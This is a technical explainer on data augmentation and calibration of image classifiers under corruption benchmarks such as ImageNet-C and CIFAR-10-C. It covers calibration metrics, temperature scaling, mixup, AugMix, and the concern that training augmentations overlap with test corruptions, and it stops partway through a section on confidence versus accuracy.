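# Data augmentation, calibration on corrupted images, and the overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions

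## Image corruption benchmarks and how calibration is measured

Data augmentation means training an image classifier on randomly altered images, such as photographs that have been rotated, shifted, recoloured or blended. This gives the classifier a wider range of images than the dataset contains and can raise its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Some augmentations, including mixup and AugMix, also make classifiers more accurate on degraded images and bring their confidence closer to how often they are right.

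Much of the evidence for these gains comes from two artificial test sets, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Here, a corruption is a low-level change to a test image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that leaves the correct label unchanged, and an augmentation is a random change to a training image. Critics object that some augmentations resemble the test corruptions, so a high score may overstate how well a model would handle other kinds of corruption.

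### The construction of ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

ImageNet contains about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, plus a separate validation set on which researchers usually report accuracy. CIFAR-10 is smaller, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, all 32 by 32 pixels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. The 15 types fall into four families, and each family has one extra corruption that does not count towards the score.

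| Family | Test corruptions | Spare corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Most of the programs imitate effects that occur in real images. Gaussian noise simulates low light, impulse noise simulates bit errors, and frost simulates ice crystals on a lens. Each corruption has five severities, from hardly noticeable to nearly unrecognisable, which gives 75 versions of every validation image. Where possible, the programs vary the corruption between images, so the fog in one image differs from the fog in another. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to the CIFAR-10 test images, for a total of 750,000 images. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved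 the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how classifiers handle damage that is new to them, so they discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask researchers who do it anyway to say so. They argue that training on these corruptions would lead people to overestimate a model's robustness, and they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it cope with other blurs. They provide four spare corruptions so that researchers can tune a method without using the test corruptions. They allow almost everything else, including additional training sets, cropping, mirroring and other distortions. This means researchers can train on distortions similar to the test corruptions. For example, the permitted distortions include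 uniform noise, although three of the 15 test corruptions are kinds of noise.

### Mean corruption error

The usual summary figure for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up these errors over the five severities, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and average the resulting ratios over the 15 corruptions:

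$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

Mean corruption error (mCE) divides a model's error on each type of corruption by AlexNet's error on the same type, then averages the ratios. The division adjusts for differences in difficulty, since fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Papers report mCE as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that later papers often use as a baseline, misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and has an mCE of 76.7.

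ResNet-50's score of 76.7 means that it makes, on average over the corruptions, about three quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet. Because the score is a ratio rather than an error rate, it can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a compact network in the same comparison, scores 104.4. Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives more weight to improvements on corruptions where AlexNet makes fewer mistakes. If AlexNet gets 90% of images wrong under one corruption and 50% under another, cutting a classifier's error by one percentage point lowers its corruption error by 1.1 points in the first case and by 2 in the second.

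Plain average error remains in use alongside mCE, sometimes within one paper. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), which introduces the augmentation of that name, reports plain error for CIFAR-10-C and mCE for ImageNet-C, so a ten-point drop means different things in the two sets of results. The ordinary ResNet-50 in *AUGMIX* has the same clean error as the one in the original benchmark paper, 23.9%, but its mCE of 80.6 differs by almost four points. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), which sets out both formulas, mentions that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C. That may or may not explain the gap, but a gap of this size is reason enough to compare mCE values only within a paper.

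A classifier that does better on clean images usually does better on corrupted ones too, so a lower mCE can reflect better clean accuracy as well as greater robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error first and so measures only how far performance drops. ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0, meaning that corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more than it reduces AlexNet's. Measures of confidence also depend on accuracy, though less obviously.

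### Calibration and its scores

For each image a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence $p$, the share that is correct equals $p$:

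$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of a hundred predictions at 80% confidence, eighty should be right. No finite test set allows a check at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

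$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and its average confidence. Take ten predictions and two bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence up to 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
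| Confidence above 0.5 | 6 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.28. The classifier is a little underconfident in the lower bin and badly overconfident in the upper one. With all ten predictions in a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.70 and the accuracy 0.50. The ECE would then be only 0.20, because the underconfidence and overconfidence partly cancel. The ECE therefore depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Hendrycks and colleagues sort the predictions by confidence and put 100 in each bin.

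Hendrycks and colleagues also prefer a different average, the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. In the example, the sum under the root is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.10, so the RMS calibration error is about 0.32. This error is never lower than the ECE computed on the same bins.

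Both measures can give a good score to a useless classifier. A CIFAR-10 classifier that ignores the picture and assigns close to 10% to each of the ten classes is right about one time in ten, with about 10% confidence, so its ECE is close to zero. Calibration measures only whether confidence matches the success rate on average, and a classifier can achieve that without telling easy images from hard ones. A low ECE therefore means little without the accuracy next to it, especially on corrupted images, where accuracy may fall a long way.

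The Brier score is harder to satisfy with empty answers. For one image it is the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the true label, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(p_k - \mathbf{1}(y = k)\bigr)^2$$

$K$ is the number of classes, and the score for a test set is the average over its images. It ranges from 0 for certainty in the right class to 2 for certainty in a wrong one. The classifier that always assigns 10% to each of the ten classes scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90, which is very poor. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. Its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, which makes it a proper scoring rule, unlike ECE.

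"Brier score" can also mean a narrower score that considers only the confidence $c$ in the chosen class and whether that choice was right, and averages $(c - \mathbf{1}(\text{right}))^2$. The relation that Hendrycks and colleagues give between RMS calibration error and the Brier score holds for this version. It equals the square of the RMS calibration error plus a "refinement" term, which is the average of $a(1 - a)$ over confidence levels, where $a$ is the accuracy at each level. For the ten predictions above, that comes to 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35. The useless classifier, with 10% confidence and 10% accuracy, gets a far better narrow score of 0.09, so whether a good Brier score rules out an uninformative model depends on which version a paper computed.

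### Temperature scaling and its limits under shift

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were mostly overconfident. Part of their explanation is that a large network, once it classifies almost all its training images correctly, can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. Their remedy is temperature scaling: divide all the logits by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. The confidence becomes

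$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.94 at $T = 1$ and 0.74 at $T = 2$. The order of the classes stays as it was, so accuracy does not change at all. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the true labels of a held-out validation set the highest likelihood. On clean test images this works remarkably well for so simple a device. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class sibling of CIFAR-10, from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%.

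They explicitly assumed that validation and test images come from the same distribution. Corrupted images break this assumption through covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the link between an image and its correct label intact. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) set the problem for much of the later work with a comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with only random flips and crops as augmentation. They tested both on 16 corruption types, one more than the standard 15, at five intensities each, for a total of 80 settings. Besides the plain network and temperature scaling, they tried several methods that combine many predictions, including ensembles and dropout. Their ensembles consisted of ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Dropout repeats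 the prediction many times with a single network, switching off random units each time.

For every method, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruptions grew more severe. The table gives the ECE at the median corruption setting and at the upper quartile, the value that a quarter of the settings exceed.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
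|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still improved calibration on corrupted images, so people overstate this result a little when they sometimes cite it as showing that the method fails under shift. However, a network that looked well calibrated on clean images could be poorly calibrated on badly corrupted ones. On CIFAR-10, the ECE with temperature scaling rose from 0.022 at the lower quartile of settings to 0.180 at the upper quartile. This happens because $T$ is a constant chosen on clean images, so it does not change when a corruption lowers accuracy. On advertising-click data with randomly reassigned category codes, temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113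 against 0.097 for the plain network.

Ensembles performed best overall, though dropout was marginally ahead at the CIFAR-10 median. Their advantage was largest under the most severe shift. Ensembles also had the lowest median Brier score, 0.299 against 0.425 for the plain network on CIFAR-10 and 0.667 against 0.733 on ImageNet, so their good calibration did not come from making vague predictions. (The paper's formula divides the score by the number of classes, but the tabulated values cannot include that division, because with 1,000 classes no score could then exceed 0.002.) To test whether size explained the result, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, but this improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium and high shift. Ensembles of five networks were enough to get most of the benefit.

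Work from 2025 and 2026 finds much the same pattern in other settings. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner, and found that ensembling was still among the most effective ways to preserve calibration. Temperature scaling on single models worked better when they added a small number of unrelated texture photographs to the validation set, but this often worsened calibration on unshifted images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, temperature scaling on clean data barely changed one model's ECE under moderate cloud corruption (0.400 before, 0.403 after), and ensembles helped only partly. Neither paper repeats the 2019 experiment on ImageNet-C.

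### The overlap objection

Augmentation can address this problem by changing what the network learns, without relying on a correction afterwards. However, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that excluding the test corruptions from training by name, as ImageNet-C requires, may not be enough. An augmentation can produce much the same visual effect by other means. For example, several shifted copies of an image, laid over one another, look like motion blur. If the benchmark gains come from such resemblances, they may not carry over to other kinds of corruption. To test this, Mintun and colleagues assembled ImageNet-C-bar, a test set of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C.

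The objection that training augmentations can overlap with test corruptions applies to error rates, but it is more serious for uncertainty estimates. Confidence estimates are most needed on unfamiliar images, where the classifier is wrong more often than usual and someone has to decide whether to rely on it. If training has already covered something close to the blur and noise of ImageNet-C, a low ECE there may only mean that these corruptions are no longer much of a shift for that network. The standard benchmark score does not show whether the network's confidence would fall along with its accuracy under a corruption that none of its augmentations resemble.

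## How mixup and AugMix work and the calibration gains reported for them

Mixup makes a training image by blending two photographs and blending their labels in the same proportion, so an image can be labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. AugMix blends altered copies of a single photograph, keeps its label, and penalises the network for giving the copies different predictions. Hendrycks and colleagues found lower calibration error on CIFAR-10-C with both methods, though researchers disagree about whether mixup improves calibration in general.

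### How mixup works

Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced mixup in 2018. During training, the program pairs images at random and draws a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. From two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ it computes

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The first equation is a weighted average of the two images, pixel by pixel. The second averages their labels with the same weights, where each label is originally 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Suppose $\lambda = 0.7$, $x_i$ shows a cat and $x_j$ a dog. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The new label is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

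Mixup's blending weight comes from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, nearly all weights fall near 0 or 1, so the images stay almost unmixed. At $\alpha = 1$ every weight is equally likely, and a large $\alpha$ makes most blends nearly even. Zhang and colleagues got their best classification results with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and found that high values made networks underfit.

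Mixed labels change what the network gains from being confident. With an ordinary label, the usual training loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1, which is the incentive behind the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described. For the blended cat and dog, the loss is

$$-0.7\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log p_{\text{dog}}$$

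For a mixup target of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, the cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network predicts those same probabilities. A network that assigns 0.99 to cat and 0.01 to dog has a loss of 1.39, more than twice as much. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in terms of logits, where a target that gives some probability to a second class stops the largest logit from growing far above the rest.

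Mixup also improves accuracy. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (Lewy and Mańdziuk, 2021) reproduces part of the original CIFAR-10 experiments, in which mixup lowered the median test error from 5.53% to 4.28%. Blending only similar images lowered it less, to 4.98%. Blending the network's internal features instead of the pixels gave errors between 4.44% and 5.95%, depending on the layer, so at one layer the error was higher than with no mixing.

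### Whether mixup improves calibration

Thulasidasan and colleagues were the first to study mixup's effect on calibration. They trained several convolutional networks on four small image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and two larger networks on ImageNet. They compared mixup with label smoothing, which moves a small fixed share of each label to the wrong classes without changing the image, and with a penalty on overly certain predictions. The table gives their results for an 18-layer residual network on clean test images.

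| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 95.12% | 2.3% | 78.28% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.16% | 1.9% | 79.57% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04% | 10.0% | 79.54% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing | 95.51% | 8.9% | 79.08% | 6.6% |

With a well-chosen $\alpha$, mixup improved both accuracy and calibration, though it lowered ECE on CIFAR-10 by only 0.4 percentage points. At $\alpha = 1$, accuracy was almost the same, but the ECE was about four times the baseline on CIFAR-10 and nearly twice the baseline on CIFAR-100, because the network became underconfident. On ImageNet, mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing with a 101-layer ResNeXt, but not with ResNet-50.

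Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether mixup's calibration benefit came from blending the images or blending the labels. When they blended the images but kept only the label of the image with the larger weight, the benefit disappeared. They concluded that training on hard labels, which put all the probability on one class, is probably one of the causes of overconfidence in neural networks.

One study tested mixup on unfamiliar inputs, though not on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. The study trained a 16-layer network on STL-10 and then showed the network ImageNet photographs from unseen classes and images of pure Gaussian noise. It measured how often a random STL-10 image received higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 50%. Mixup raised this figure from 80.6% to 83.3% for the unseen classes and from 73.3% to 95.9% for noise. When increasing amounts of random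 noise were added to STL-10 images, the mixup network also lost accuracy more slowly than the ordinary one, and its confidence declined gradually along with its accuracy. Mixup adds no noise during training, so training on noise cannot explain this result, but the result comes from one network and one dataset.

Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020) argue in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* that mixup does not guarantee calibration. Mixup trains the network's probabilities to change linearly between training images of different classes. The real classes may overlap more or less than this implies, and mixup does not account for the actual overlap, so it can reduce overconfidence too much or too little.

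They trained residual networks, wide residual networks and densely connected networks on five datasets and averaged the results for each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Birds covers 200 bird species, and Cars covers 196 car models.

| Dataset | Accuracy without mixup | Accuracy with mixup | ECE without mixup | ECE with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.76% | 96.01% | 3.41% | 4.35% |
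| CIFAR-100 | 77.21% | 80.04% | 11.57% | 3.71% |
| SVHN | 96.32% | 96.41% | 1.90% | 5.00% |
| Birds | 78.51% | 79.63% | 2.39% | 14.22% |
| Cars | 86.74% | 86.67% | 2.06% | 18.13% |

Mixup improved calibration only on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary networks were badly calibrated. On the other four datasets, the ordinary networks had an ECE below 3.5%, so there was little overconfidence to remove. This is what we would expect if mixup lowers confidence by an amount that depends little on how overconfident the network was.

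Maroñas and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the earlier ones because they used deeper networks, such as a 101-layer ResNet. The strength of the mixing may also matter. They used the original mixup paper's settings for the datasets it covered, and Thulasidasan and colleagues, who found that $\alpha = 1$ raised the ECE, report that earlier CIFAR studies used that value. If mixing strength explains part of the difference, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Maroñas and colleagues partly corrected the miscalibration by adding a loss term that pulls the average confidence in a group of predictions towards the group's accuracy. This cut the ECE of mixup networks to 4.95% on Birds and 2.84% on Cars.

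### How AugMix works

AugMix starts from simple image operations, such as rotating, shifting or posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels). Applying many operations in a row gives variety, but it soon produces pictures that no longer look like photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore apply a few short sequences separately and average the results. For each training image the procedure is:

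1. Build three chains of operations. Each chain has one, two or three randomly chosen operations, with a random strength wherever the operation allows one.
2. Apply each chain to the original image, which gives three altered copies.
3. Draw three weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the Beta distribution to more than two shares, and average the copies with these weights.
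4. Draw another weight $m$ from a Beta distribution and blend the average with the original image.

In one formula:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

By default both distributions have the parameter 1, so no combination of weights is more likely than another.

For example, a pixel might have brightness 200. The first chain rotates the image, the second shifts and posterises it, and the third rotates, posterises and shifts it. Each chain moves the picture, so the same position in the three copies holds different values, say 120, 160 and 64. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average of the copies is 60 + 48 + 12.8 = 120.8. With $m = 0.4$, the final value is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 120.8, or about 152. The original contributes 40% of the final image, and the three copies contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. The result looks like the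 original photograph with fainter, displaced versions laid over it.

The second part of AugMix is a consistency loss. The program runs the procedure twice to get two different augmented images, and the network makes a prediction for each of them and for the original. Call the three sets of class probabilities $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their average $M$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

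$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\bigr)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M] = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/M_k)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p$ and $M$ are identical and grows as they become more different. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss on the original image plus a multiple of JS.

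Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original image and 0.6 for each of the two augmented images. The average is 0.7, the three KL terms are 0.116, 0.023 and 0.023, and JS is about 0.054. If all three probabilities were 0.7, JS would be zero.

Unlike mixup, AugMix leaves the labels hard, so the classification loss on the original image still falls as the network becomes more confident in the label. The consistency loss penalizes high confidence on a clean photograph combined with low confidence on a slightly altered version. It does not reward calibration directly, since three identical predictions of 99% incur no penalty even if they are wrong.

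### The exclusion rule

AugMix follows a stricter rule on training augmentations than the ImageNet-C benchmark does. Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from AutoAugment, an earlier augmentation method, but removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square of the image) because these may overlap with ImageNet-C. They also used no operation that adds noise or blur.

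The rule applies only to individual operations, so it does not prevent the blur-like effect of averaging shifted copies of an image. It was still a serious attempt to keep the training augmentations separate from the test corruptions, and Hendrycks and colleagues applied much the same standard to the competing methods.

Five other augmentations appear often in later comparisons:

- AutoAugment searches for the combination of image operations that gives the best accuracy on a chosen task. Hendrycks and colleagues write AutoAugment* for their version, which leaves out the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C.
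- Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a randomly placed square of the image. Lewy and Mańdziuk explain that it aims to combine the accuracy of Cutout with the robustness that networks gain from training on noise.
- Adversarial noise training (ANT), which Rusak and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a small noise generator together with the classifier. The generator looks for the noise that causes the most mistakes, and the classifier trains on images with that noise.
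- Stylized-ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of various paintings. This keeps the shapes of objects but replaces their textures, so a network has to rely more on shape.
- DeepAugment passes photographs through a network that normally reproduces or enhances images, after randomly altering that network's internal values. The resulting pictures are recognisable but have distortions that no simple filter would produce.

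Patch Gaussian and ANT both train on noise, which is also in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore replaced Patch Gaussian with "Patch Uniform", which uses uniform noise, in their ImageNet comparison. This satisfies the rule against training on test corruptions, although uniform and Gaussian noise look very similar.

### Results for AugMix

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four convolutional architectures with each method on the CIFAR datasets, and the table gives the averages over the four. "Standard" means training with only random flips and crops.

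| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error | CIFAR-10-C RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0% | 55.6% | 23.0% |
| Mixup | 23.5% | 52.6% | 11.4% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 38.3% | 8.5% |

AugMix had the lowest error rate and the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10-C with all four architectures, though its calibration error ranged from 5.2% to 11.7% across them. Mixup halved the calibration error but lowered the error rate by much less, and it made the networks' confidence on clean images less accurate.

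On ImageNet, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean-image error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Also training on Stylized-ImageNet lowered mCE further to 64.9 but raised clean-image error to 25.2%. As the corruptions became more severe, classification error increased, but the RMS calibration error of AugMix networks and ensembles stayed roughly level. Ovadia and colleagues had found that temperature scaling did not keep calibration error level in this way.

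These results were the best published at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered, using a wide residual network.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| AutoAugment* | 23.9% | 49.6% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains, without consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
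| Full AugMix | 11.2% | 35.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, one random chain per image accounts for 9.9 of the 15.7 percentage points that AugMix gains. It also does far better than AutoAugment*, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as evidence that variety matters more than careful tuning. On ImageNet-C, however, AutoAugment* does better, with an mCE of 72.7 compared with 76.1 for the random chain. More mixing does not always help either, since adding AugMix to mixup raised the CIFAR-10-C error from 11.2% to 13.3%.

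The ablation measures only error, so it doesn't show which part of AugMix improves calibration. The consistency loss could plausibly be responsible because it acts directly on the predicted probabilities, but much of the gain could also come from the higher accuracy that more varied training images produce.

### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

Recent training recipes usually combine several augmentations. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, compare single methods with a modern recipe for the PyTorch software library. The recipe uses mixup along with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, and TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random strength. It also includes label smoothing and random erasing, and it trains for 600 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of 90. These are their results for ResNet-50:

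| Training | Epochs | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 75.7% | 76.7 |
| Label smoothing | 90 | 76.6% | 75.2 |
| AugMix | 90 | 76.2% | 72.8 |
| Mixup | 90 | 76.7% | 71.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 90 | 76.7% | 70.3 |
| Modern recipe | 600 | 80.7% | 66.5 |

In this comparison AugMix improves on the baseline by only 3.9 points of mCE, against 12.2 in the original paper, and mixup does slightly better than AugMix. Training was shorter than the 180 epochs Hendrycks and colleagues used for AugMix. Yang and colleagues also used standard PyTorch modules, and PyTorch's version of AugMix mixes the images but does not include the consistency loss, so they probably trained their network without it. Results labeled "AugMix" can therefore come from noticeably different methods.

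The recipe does not follow AugMix's exclusion rule. Like the baseline, it uses colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation. Brightness and contrast are also two of the 15 test corruptions. This overlap is unremarkable for a recipe meant to produce good classifiers, but it makes the benchmark score harder to interpret as performance on unfamiliar corruptions.

Yang and colleagues compare the recipes by accuracy and mCE. Papers that measure calibration often do so on clean images. *InstructMixup* (2026), a variant that edits selected parts of an image, reports an ECE of 2.8% on CIFAR-100, the lowest among the mixup methods it compares. For corrupted images, it reports only error rates, on ImageNet with Gaussian noise or with randomly replaced content. The paper attributes its good calibration to hard labels, because soft labels may conflict with what the picture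 shows. This seems to conflict with the finding of Thulasidasan and colleagues that mixup lost its calibration benefit under hard labels. Both claims could be true if editing small regions leaves the correct class obvious but blending two images equally does not.

*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration on clean and corrupted images, using an 18-layer residual network. Mixup lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 17.56% to 12.44% but raised it on clean CIFAR-10 from 3.34% to 14.03%. Ordinary networks are very overconfident on corrupted images, so a method that lowers confidence on all images can improve calibration on corrupted ones without responding to the corruption.

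They also tested NoisyMix, which mixes images and internal features, adds noise, and trains for stable predictions. On CIFAR-100-C it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 71.6%, while mixup reached only 53.3%. However, its ECE was 21.9%, lower than the 27.0% for ordinary training but higher than the 11.6% for mixup. On CIFAR-10-C its ECE was 20.76%, worse than ordinary training. Hu and colleagues reduced these calibration errors with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly. The penalty lowered NoisyMix's ECE on CIFAR-10-C to 7.77% with almost no change in accuracy.

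*Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) treats the choice of $\alpha$, which controls the strength of mixing, as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. In its tests on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, most calibration methods still did poorly under severe corruption.

### What a comparison on one benchmark can show

Testing several methods on the same corrupted images shows which makes fewer mistakes on those corruptions and which has confidence closer to its accuracy. It is harder to tell whether a gain came from general robustness or from overlap between the corrupted images and the training images.

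The scores for individual corruptions might help show whether the gains come from training augmentations that resemble the test corruptions. If they do, an augmentation that adds noise should help most with the three noise corruptions. The table below gives the average drop in corruption error compared with standard training, based on the ImageNet-C results of Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Method | Adds noise in training | Drop on 3 noise corruptions | Drop on 12 other corruptions |
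|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Uniform | yes | 12.0 | 5.1 |
| One random chain per image | no | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| AutoAugment* | no | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | no | 10.7 | 6.5 |
| AugMix | no | 14.3 | 11.8 |

Every method in the table helps more with noise than with other corruptions, including the methods that never add noise. This difference is expected for Patch Uniform under the overlap objection, but it is even larger for single random chains. Noise may be the easiest of these corruptions to improve on, so a large gain on noise is weak evidence that a method trained on something similar.

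AugMix's results are just as ambiguous. Its largest improvements are on contrast, where corruption error falls by 21 points, and on motion blur, where it falls by 18. The contrast gain looks like real generalization because Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the contrast operation. But averaging misaligned copies of a photograph flattens its contrast and smears its edges, so the model may still have trained on something close to both corruptions.

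A companion test set, ImageNet-P, allows a partial check because it includes changes that AugMix does train on. Its short videos each show a photograph gradually changing, and the score is how often a model's prediction switches between neighbouring frames, relative to AlexNet. AugMix lowered this rate from 43 to 25 for shifts and from 53 to 32 for rotations, which are both among its operations. The rate fell further for motion blur, from 62 to 30, and for snow, from 66 to 38. AugMix therefore helped most with changes outside its list of operations, although the blur result is open to the same doubt as before, and a stable prediction can still be wrong.

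Only the predictions can be analyzed by corruption, because the published calibration results for CIFAR-10-C combine all 15 corruptions into a single figure per network. We therefore cannot tell whether AugMix's confidence was as reliable under snow or JPEG compression as under motion blur.

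## Whether calibration improves only because accuracy improves

A network's calibration error on corrupted images falls if the network classifies more of them correctly or if it becomes less confident. If accuracy rose because the training images resembled the test corruptions, the accompanying improvement in calibration depends on the same resemblance, so the overlap objection applies to it too. Lower confidence doesn't require that resemblance, but a network that is less confident on every image has not learned which images are hard.

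### The gap between confidence and accuracy

The ECE is never smaller than the difference between a network's average confidence and its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \bigl|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr|$$

Overconfident and underconfident bins cancel out in the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but they add up in the ECE. When a network is overconfident in every bin, nothing cancels and the ECE equals the gap. An ordinary network on badly corrupted images comes close to this, so its ECE is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy. The RMS calibration error is never below the ECE, so it is also at least as large as the gap.

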